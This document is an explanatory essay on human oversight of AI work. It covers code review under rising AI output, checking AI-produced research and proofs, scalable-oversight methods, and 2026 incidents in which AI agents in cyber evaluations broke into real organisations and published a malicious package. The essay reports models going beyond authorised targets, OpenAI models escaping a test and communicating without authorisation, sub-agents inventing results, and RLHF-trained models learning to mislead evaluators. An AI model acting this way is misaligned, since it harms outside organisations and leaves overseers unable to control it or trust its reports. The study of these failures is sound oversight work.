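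*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a finding that some people also treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Reading the plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood request before the agent spends an hour on the wrong thing, but the plan is poor evidence about the code. In the billing task, a plan could correctly include a step to subtract refunds while the code ignored them, and a reviewer who had read the plan would then have one more reason not to test a refund.

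The interviews show that capable people use these shortcuts, but not how often, or how many faults get through as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers as choosing efficient oversight over perfect oversight. That is sensible for many changes, since reviewing everything carefully would use up much of the time the agent saved, but it is hard to know which changes need a closer review.

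### Twice as much code for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company where the queue of code awaiting review grew quickly. Participants in the experiment had no such queue of other people's work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company, a mid-sized business software firm, told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He proposed measuring output by merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into the shared program.

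The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025. The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

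The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
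| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so by this measure reviewers did not become lazier. They commented on more pull requests in total, roughly in line with the growth in their number. The company seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, so most of the additional code was approved without comment or not reviewed by a human.

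A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the middle row doesn't measure carelessness. AI reviewers also took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. They may catch some faults better than a hurried colleague would, but He et al. did not measure how many faults either kind of reviewer caught.

The reviewers scrutinised AI-written code at least as much as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The change affected the whole workflow, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried that label.

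Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the repositories of 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very active contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments than pull requests from humans. The amount of review AI code receives evidently varies between projects, so the software company's figures should not be generalised to the whole industry.

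### Why steady revert rates settle little

If less review had let many more faults through, the company might have had to revert, or undo, more of its changes. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline. The merge rate was also fairly steady, drifting down from 91% to 85%.

The merge rate is almost useless as a measure of quality here, because the reviewers who decide what to merge were under pressure. Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after the code is in use. A sudden collapse in quality would probably have led to more reverts, so He and colleagues reasonably conclude that there wasn't one. But several kinds of decline in quality would leave the revert rate unchanged.

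Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it. Suppose the refund error from the billing task reached a real company. It might go unnoticed until a customer complained or an accountant noticed the wrong totals. By then other code might depend on the faulty function, so an engineer would write a correction instead of reverting the original change, and the revert rate would never include the error. Reduced human attention lets a silent defect through and also makes a colleague less likely to spot it later.

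Bug fixes are therefore worth checking too. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, while pull requests overall had grown to 1.8 times theirs. The additional fixes could be repairs to faulty new code, or AI could have helped developers clear a backlog of old bugs. The researchers tried to tell these apart by looking at what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. Developers opened more bug fixes than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount. This is mildly reassuring, but the data didn't show which files each change touched, so a fix in that week might have had nothing to do with the earlier change.

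The share of changes that the company reverted fell because other pull requests grew faster than reverts. Reverts per developer still rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, so the company was undoing more changes than before, and a faulty change can harm customers however many sound ones the company makes.

The study also ended in April 2026, when AI use was still rising steeply, so faults in the newest code had had little time to surface. To find out whether quality held, the company could have asked experts to look for faults in a random sample of merged changes from before and after the mandate, without telling them when each change was made or whether AI wrote it.

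### Amazon's outages and the disputed senior review

A natural response to overloaded or inexperienced reviewers is to bring in senior ones, and Amazon appeared to do that in March 2026 with a rule requiring senior sign-off. The Decoder based its account of the rule on reporting by the Financial Times, which had obtained an internal email and a briefing. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four severe incidents hit the company's retail website in one week. During one, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours.

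Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It also says that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved AI tools, the one in which an engineer followed bad advice drawn from an outdated wiki. Amazon says its systems let that mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

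The leaked documents suggest that AI worried the company more than this implies. According to Roytburg, an early draft of a document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. A senior vice president also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that covered about 335 important systems and required two reviews of each change.

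These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If Amazon required two reviewers for every change to a critical system, it could tighten review and still truthfully deny having a special rule for engineers who use AI. That is a guess, and Amazon has an interest in playing down the role of tools it sells. The reports support the claim that Amazon planned more scrutiny for critical systems, but whether it ever required senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes remains in dispute.

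### What senior review could add, and what it costs

A senior engineer could have helped with the outdated wiki, because someone who has run a system for years may know that a page is out of date or that a harmless-looking setting affects the whole shop. Most of Dissanayake's participants lacked this competence when they missed a defect. But the senior engineer would have needed to know where the advice came from, since a reviewer who sees only the final change may find it plausible.

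Seniority doesn't guarantee detection either. The advanced programmers in the experiment still left three in seven silent defects (43%) unresolved. Two such people reviewing the same code would together leave about 18% unresolved if their misses were independent. The true gain would probably be smaller, because some faults, like the overlapping classes, are hard for nearly everyone.

Review also can't help when a change never reaches a reviewer. According to NDTV, the change that caused the 5 March outage skipped the formal approval process. The remedy in that case is software that blocks the release of unapproved changes. Amazon also admitted that a mistake spread too far, which suggests releasing changes to a small part of the shop first. That limits the damage even when every reviewer has missed the fault.

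The time needed for senior review can be estimated from He and colleagues' figures. Suppose a senior engineer must approve everything from five colleagues and spends 20 minutes on each pull request. At the software company's earlier rate of pull requests, this would take about 35 hours a month. At the April 2026 rate, it would take about 74 hours, nearly half of a full-time job. If the engineer still has only 35 hours, each review must take less than ten minutes, and the organisation is again relying on quick approvals, this time by its most expensive staff.

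Amazon may have had little engineering time to spare. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that the company cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and that several engineers said this left them handling more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. Senior engineers who review all day also build less, and building is how they learned the systems well enough to judge other people's changes.

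Senior review therefore makes most sense for changes that could affect many customers, whether or not AI helped to write them. The engineer who followed the bad advice had not merged any AI-written code, so a rule that applied only to such code would not have covered the one incident that Amazon connects with AI.

Amazon does not appear to have published any results from the 90-day reset. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. That removes one reason to produce code faster than colleagues can read it, but it does not show that the additional review prevented outages. Even a fall in outages would be hard to attribute to the review, because Amazon also updated its internal guidance and, according to NDTV, required engineers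 to document their changes before release.

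## Checking AI-produced research: reviewers who must split the work into parts

A research paper often can't be checked the way code can, by running it, because its conclusion depends on which data the researchers chose, what they measured and what they compared it with. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents do this kind of research and unusually well-qualified reviewers judge the results.

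Agents running the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

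The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and produced finished papers. The reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found much the same weaknesses.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions with their own methods, which they may have preferred. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the reviews list specific faults that other experts can check for in the papers, so the rejections do not rest only on the reviewers' taste.

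### What the original authors noticed

One question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to use information from inside the model to design an alarm for harmful changes in the data. It tried several internal signals, found none that worked well, and concluded that looking inside the model gave no advantage. It recommended a simpler alarm that uses only the model's predictions.

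Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, agreed from his own experience that those signals do not work. But he rejected the conclusion, because the failure of a few signals does not show that every signal would fail. A careful reader from another field might also have noticed this flaw.

Other faults took specialist knowledge to see. Nguyen recognised the recommended alarm as either an existing method or part of another one. He could not tell which, because the main text and an appendix described different procedures. He also knew that the code for a competing method was public, but the agent had compared its alarm with a version of that method it had written itself.

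The other question was whether people can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent tried to produce harmful behaviour in the model and failed. David Africa, the reviewer, knew that such behaviour is hard to produce even under good conditions, and he attributed the failure largely to the agent's small training sets. Someone without his experience could have mistaken the failure for a finding about the model.

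For both papers, the agents also supplied code to reproduce the results and described the papers' limitations at length, which usually reassures readers. Nguyen praised the honesty of the paper he reviewed but gave it the lowest possible score.

Few organisations can find a reviewer who has spent months on the same question, and ordinary expert review is much less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

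### Splitting a result into parts

Decomposition, which means splitting a large piece of work into parts that someone can check separately, is a way to get more out of reviewers who know less. For a research result it takes four steps:

1. State exactly what the result claims.
2. List everything that must be true for the claim to hold.
3. Give each item on the list a test, and decide who or what can carry it out.
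4. Check the joins. The parts must use the same definitions, data and methods, and together they must support the claim.

The TabPFN agent claimed, in effect, to have a new alarm that beats earlier ones. The table splits that claim into parts and adds what Nguyen's review found.

| What must be true | Test | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier methods ran as their inventors intended | Run the published code on the same data | The agent had written its own version of one of them |
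| The advantage holds on realistic data | Use data that changed in real life | The alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, and the agent did not compare it with the earlier methods there |
| The alarm is new | Ask a specialist to look for earlier versions | It matched one existing method or part of another |
| The alarm tested is the alarm described | Compare the main text, the appendix and the code | The main text and the appendix disagreed |

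The last row is a join between two descriptions. Either could be sound by itself, and a reviewer finds the problem only by reading them side by side. The agent's conclusion about internal signals also failed at a join, because each experiment may have been correct but the conclusion went beyond what they supported together.

Once the list exists, people with less knowledge can do much of the work. A junior engineer could run the published code or compare the appendix with the main text. Writing the list is harder, because nobody will test an item that the list's writers didn't think of.

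### Faults in the joins

Suppose that 30% of the faults in AI-produced studies lie in the joins between parts, and that reviewers catch 90% of the faults inside parts but none in the joins. Out of 100 faults, 70 lie inside parts and reviewers catch 63 of those, so their overall catch rate is 63%. A manager who tested them only on single parts would believe it was 90%.

| | Caught inside parts | Caught in joins | Caught overall |
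|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 0% | 63% |
| Perfect checking of parts | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Some checking of joins | 90% | 50% | 78% |

Catching half the faults in the joins between parts helps more than checking the parts perfectly. Splitting the work more finely can also make review less effective. Smaller parts are easier to check, but there are more possible joins between them, because five parts form ten pairs and ten parts form 45. If finer splitting raised detection inside parts to 95% but put 40% of the faults in the joins, reviewers who caught none of the faults in the joins would catch only 57% overall.

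Each lead agent gave jobs to subordinate agents and was told to double-check their work. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate had invented or misrepresented results, and the lead agent had caught all five. Five cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, especially as people reading the logs may have missed others. The finished papers still contained a method described in two incompatible ways and a conclusion that did not follow from the experiments.

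### Whether people can check work this way

Research on "factored cognition" asks whether a group can do a complex task when each person sees only a small piece of it. The research organisation Ought tested this with short arguments about film reviews. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues showed each participant one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by spotting an implausible step in the argument. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. An AI-produced paper has many more steps, and judging them takes far more background knowledge.

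Those participants received arguments that were already in steps. In *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022), the researchers also split the work in advance. Twenty people used a language model both through a single prompt and through a chain of small tasks, in which each output fed into the next. With the chain they produced better results and felt more in control, partly because they could see and correct the intermediate outputs. The study is good evidence that a sensible split helps people, but it doesn't show that people can make one.

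Reviewers may struggle to split the work into parts. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, 2024) argues that generative AI requires people to monitor their own thinking. Users need to know their goal well enough to break it down, and how far to trust their own judgement of an answer. The paper draws on earlier psychology and does not test reviewers. The second requirement looks hard to meet, because programmers in the experiment on silent defects felt almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had not. Reviewers with the same problem cannot tell which parts to pass to someone else.

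A more recent experiment suggests that people may not be the best ones to divide up the work. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, had 32 people plan a trip or outline a story with a language model. Each person led one task as usual, calling on the AI when they wanted it. In the other, the AI divided up the work and asked the person for a preference, an idea or a decision when it needed one. People and AI together did better when the AI led, and people also found the work less demanding on the kind of task AI excels at.

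That is encouraging for productivity, but the tasks lasted only 15 minutes, used the old model GPT-4o and did not test whether people noticed the AI's mistakes. An AI that divides up the work also determines what the person sees. If it leaves a necessary condition off the list, the person may answer every question correctly and never learn that something is missing.

Proposals for managing AI work tend to assume that reviewers have the skill to judge it. Bara (2026) points out in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that work with AI, that organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, yet checking its output requires those same people's skills. The framework assigns every AI output a named human owner and sets aside time for checking, but Bara leaves testing it in real teams to future work.

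Splitting an AI-produced study into parts is a sensible way to check it, but nobody appears to have measured directly whether reviewers can list what such a study depends on and find the faults in the joins between its parts. The experiments tested related skills, such as judging a step that someone else had already identified. An organisation could test its own reviewers by planting errors within parts and in the joins between them, then comparing reviewers who follow the four steps with those who only read the paper.

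### Answers that convince without being right

Checking gets even harder when training rewards a model for persuading its reviewers. Many developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't recognise the right answer, this training may not make the model more accurate.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a reading question or a programming problem. After training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

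Nobody had told the models to deceive. In the reading task they learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and in programming they learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The models are now old and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how well an expert would judge a paper after spending a day on it. The result still shows that a reviewer's approval becomes weaker evidence of quality once a model has been trained on approval.

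Checking the work in parts offers some protection, since a reviewer who checks each quotation will find an invented one. But a model trained against such checks might learn to make its mistakes where nobody checks, and the connections between the parts are an obvious place for them.

### Critiques and debates

If reviewers miss faults, another AI model can look for them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* reports that people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, including deliberately planted ones, than people who worked alone.

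McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended this to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. People inserted bugs into code that a model had written, and the researchers trained a critic model to find them. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that the work concentrated on errors that a critic can point to in one place and left for later those spread across an answer, which include most faults in the joins between parts.

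The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had a harder task and newer AI reviewers. A separate agent reviewed their drafts without seeing anything else, and the agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For example, Africa complained that the personality traits looked hand-picked, and the AI review included the objection that the agent had chosen the most favorable case possible.

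The AI reviews listed fatal flaws next to minor ones without showing which mattered most, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews' verdict was usually a "weak reject", milder than the experts' verdicts. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. A human reviewer who receives thirty objections of apparently equal importance has a similar problem, and needs enough knowledge to identify the two that are fatal.

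The agents' own reviewer did not accept a draft in any of about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it would have rejected good papers too.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge may be able to follow a dispute about a flaw they could not have found alone. But an early study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, found that people did no better after reading arguments and rebuttals for both answers.

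Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a much better result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debating models could read a story that the judges could not. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which seems to contradict Wen's result. This is probably because each debater had an opponent with the same text, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so invented quotations were easy to expose.

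Later work suggests that the benefit depends on the task. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Debate helped most clearly, compared with letting the judge answer alone, when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. Results on other tasks were mixed.

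A research paper resembles a long argument that both sides can read. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows one must be wrong but cannot find which. The judge then sees a detailed case on one side and a vague objection on the other. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which one model splits a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win under certain assumptions, but a proof about idealised debaters doesn't show that human judges would do well with real papers.

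### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has proof assistants, a kind of check that most research lacks. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules of logic. Each step may use only definitions, assumptions and results that Lean has already accepted, so Lean checks how the parts of the proof fit together as well as the parts themselves.

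Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and so do most AI models. When OpenAI submitted AI-written proofs for a research-level challenge in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October the company published far more manuscripts than experts could review quickly. There were 722, in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

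Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-produced mathematics papers had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. One of the three had a plus or minus sign wrong, which invalidated its argument. The other two used a construction that depended on that argument, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A reviewer who read only one of those two could have found every step in it sound.

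When results depend on one another, as these do, reviewers should first map which manuscripts rely on which, then start with the ones that most others use. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that the error had spread and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

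OpenAI says its own audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The difference matters because a company that finds its own errors within a day gives more reason to trust the remaining manuscripts than one that waits for complaints. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

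If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results have no Lean proof. Checking them by hand at a week each would take one person more than four years, and nobody is an expert in all the fields involved. Translating a proof into Lean can be much quicker for the model. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

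### What a person still has to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot tell whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

Goldbach's conjecture, which has no accepted proof, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model writes the conjecture in Lean with a faulty definition that counts every odd number as prime. The formal statement then means that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, which is easy to prove because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and the press could report that an AI had solved Goldbach's conjecture.

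Lean's own conventions can cause less obvious errors. Its natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) cannot be negative, so 3 minus 5 equals 0, and a formula that looks familiar may mean something else. A formal statement can also include an assumption that is never true, and then any conclusion follows. The reviewer therefore has to read the statement, its definitions and any extra assumptions, then test them on simple cases. For example, asking whether 9 counts as prime would expose the faulty Goldbach definition.

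Checking that the formal statement matches the original problem is much less work than checking a long proof, but it still takes someone who understands the problem. The check matters even more when the same model finds the proof and formalises it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that this was the case for ten results announced before the October release, with the model that found the arguments also writing the Lean versions. A model that has misunderstood a problem may make the same mistake in the formal statement. A mathematician could reduce that risk by writing the formal statement before the model starts looking for a proof.

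A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that a website listed the problems as open only because the person who runs it did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Lean would have accepted those proofs. Nguyen caught a similar problem in the TabPFN paper only because he knew the earlier work.

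A formal proof also does not show that anyone needs the result. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, Infobae reports.

### Assigning work by how easily someone can check it

Organisations can consider the cost of checking an AI's work before they assign it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, ranks tasks by how hard and expensive it is to confirm the result. It treats mathematical proofs as easy to confirm and gives open-ended research as an example of work that needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight.

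Under "contract-first decomposition", a task is delegated only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified by an available method, such as a formal proof or an automatic test. The delegator therefore decides how to check the work before assigning it, whereas organisations usually decide this after receiving the finished work.

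The rule would have helped with parts of the two rejected papers. Both ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which an automatic check would have caught. A delegator could also have required the agent to run the published code of competing methods. But the task "decide whether signals inside the model can work" can't be split into parts that can each be tested automatically. Someone has to judge how much evidence would justify the conclusion, and splitting the work further only moves that judgement to the step where the parts are combined.

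Long chains of delegation have the same weakness. Under the proposal, if agent A gives work to B and B gives part of it to C, B checks C's part and passes a signed confirmation to A. The signature shows who did the check but not whether B did it well. Tomašev and colleagues accept that verification can fail and that errors may surface long after a task has closed, so they add ways to dispute results and to lower an agent's reputation afterwards. They also suggest giving people some tasks that an AI could do, so that people remain able to judge the AI's work. The paper describes a design and reports no experiment showing that it catches more faults.

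The idea is still useful for deciding where to use a scarce expert. The agents could do the engineering, and other people or software could check most of it by rerunning the code. Expert judgement mattered most when the agents chose their data and gave up on ideas, which they did early. The agent working on personality traits settled on a method after about five hours, although it had planned to explore for 42. The TabPFN agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. An expert who looked at its test data then could have told it that the evidence was too weak to reject any of them. Kirgis and colleagues did not test such a review, because they wanted to know what the agents could do without one.

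## Who was responsible for the limits: AI laboratories' agent tests in 2026

Kirgis and colleagues let their agents work for days without an expert, and the worst result was two bad papers. AI laboratories also let agents work alone when they test how well a model can break into computer systems. In 2026, models in several of these tests attacked real organisations.

The tests, called cyber evaluations, normally take place on a simulated network. In a common version, the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Laboratories switch off the safeguards that would block hacking to find out what the model can do without them. That leaves only the instructions, the network's separation from the internet and anyone watching to keep the model inside the test.

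### Anthropic and its contractor

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, built by the contractor Irregular, were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the connection until July.

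In the most serious case, Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. The model had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another case, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

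The instructions described the environment but did not forbid anything or list which systems belonged to the exercise, so when the description turned out to be wrong, no rule barred the models from targeting real companies. One model recognised that its target was real but continued, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic later replayed parts of that run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. A clear written limit would probably have helped with that model, though it might not have stopped the others.

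The evidence shows that the companies misunderstood each other about the internet connection, but it does not establish that the boundary between their responsibilities was unclear. Anthropic did not say in its July and August statements whether either company had the job of checking the connection. If Irregular or a team at Anthropic had that job, someone failed to do it, and the remedy would be different if nobody had the job. Anthropic says that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That attitude is useful for making repairs, but it does not settle who was responsible at the time. A fixed priority rule like the one for pilots would not have helped, because nobody had given the models conflicting orders.

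Models from Meta and Google also reached real organisations in tests with Irregular. Meta disclosed in early August that its model had breached an outside company, according to DHInsights. The breach and the shared contractor don't show who had checked the network, who was watching or who could stop the run. The three laboratories may have divided these jobs differently, so Anthropic's explanation may not apply to Meta or Google.

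### Long runs without a monitor

A monitor would have had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas the driver in Tempe had a few seconds. But the company had apparently assigned nobody to watch these runs live. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally had software review a sample of the records afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

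On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic did not begin its own review until 23 July, after that disclosure. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. Anthropic clearly had the authority to stop the tests, but it does not say in its statements whether Irregular's staff could also have stopped a run.

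Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed an incident because the AI agent searching the records left out some runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. One contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as severe.

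Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked Anthropic whether anyone saw unusual network traffic before 23 July and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply did not address the question and that nothing in it suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He cannot show that they never would have, but the company's records of a break-in went unread for seven months, which is a long time.

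Outsiders dealt with the malicious package before Anthropic knew about it. Tanrıverdi reports in *Forscher stoppt Späh-Software von Anthropic* that Kamil Mańkowski, a security researcher in Vienna, examined it on 18 July and sent PyPI a warning. Mańkowski runs an automated laboratory that checks new Python software and sends him up to 100 alerts a day. Anthropic says that PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically. Both accounts could be true if those systems act on researchers' reports. Anthropic also says that the package was available for roughly an hour, but Hakan (2026) found a registry record, described in *Edition 14*, showing that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Either way, the package was unavailable five days before Anthropic began its review.

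### When one organisation had every role

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July, although no contractor was involved who could have misunderstood. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

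AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that such instructions were necessary. Mistakes in some task instructions also led agents to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

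| | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the limits | Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular built the environment | AISI |
| Who verified them | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who watched the runs | Apparently nobody while they were under way | A security team with general network monitoring |
| Who could stop them | Anthropic; not stated for Irregular | AISI |
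| Who told those affected | Anthropic | AISI |

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had begun unsanctioned activity on 25 July, and the monitoring that caught it was not designed for supervising the test.

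Both organisations acted quickly once they knew, but finding out took up to three days at AISI and months at Anthropic. AISI's staff had clear authority to stop everything without asking another company, but this did not help them notice that something was wrong. AISI's faster detection is also poor evidence for keeping tests in-house, since its agent happened to use a network that security teams watch for.

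### Noticing without reporting

OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the Hugging Face attack, which Casar's letter cites, that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May. Nobody escalated the significance of this, and OpenAI disclosed the attack almost two months later. Adding another person to watch the same messages might have achieved little, because the team needed to know which observations to report and someone had to be responsible for acting on the report. It is uncertain whether an earlier warning would have prevented the attack, since the team could see agents exchanging messages without knowing what the agents would do next.

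Warnings can be slow to reach the organisation affected. In another OpenAI incident, the company's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not notify the government until 10 September. In October it admitted that its response had been inadequate.

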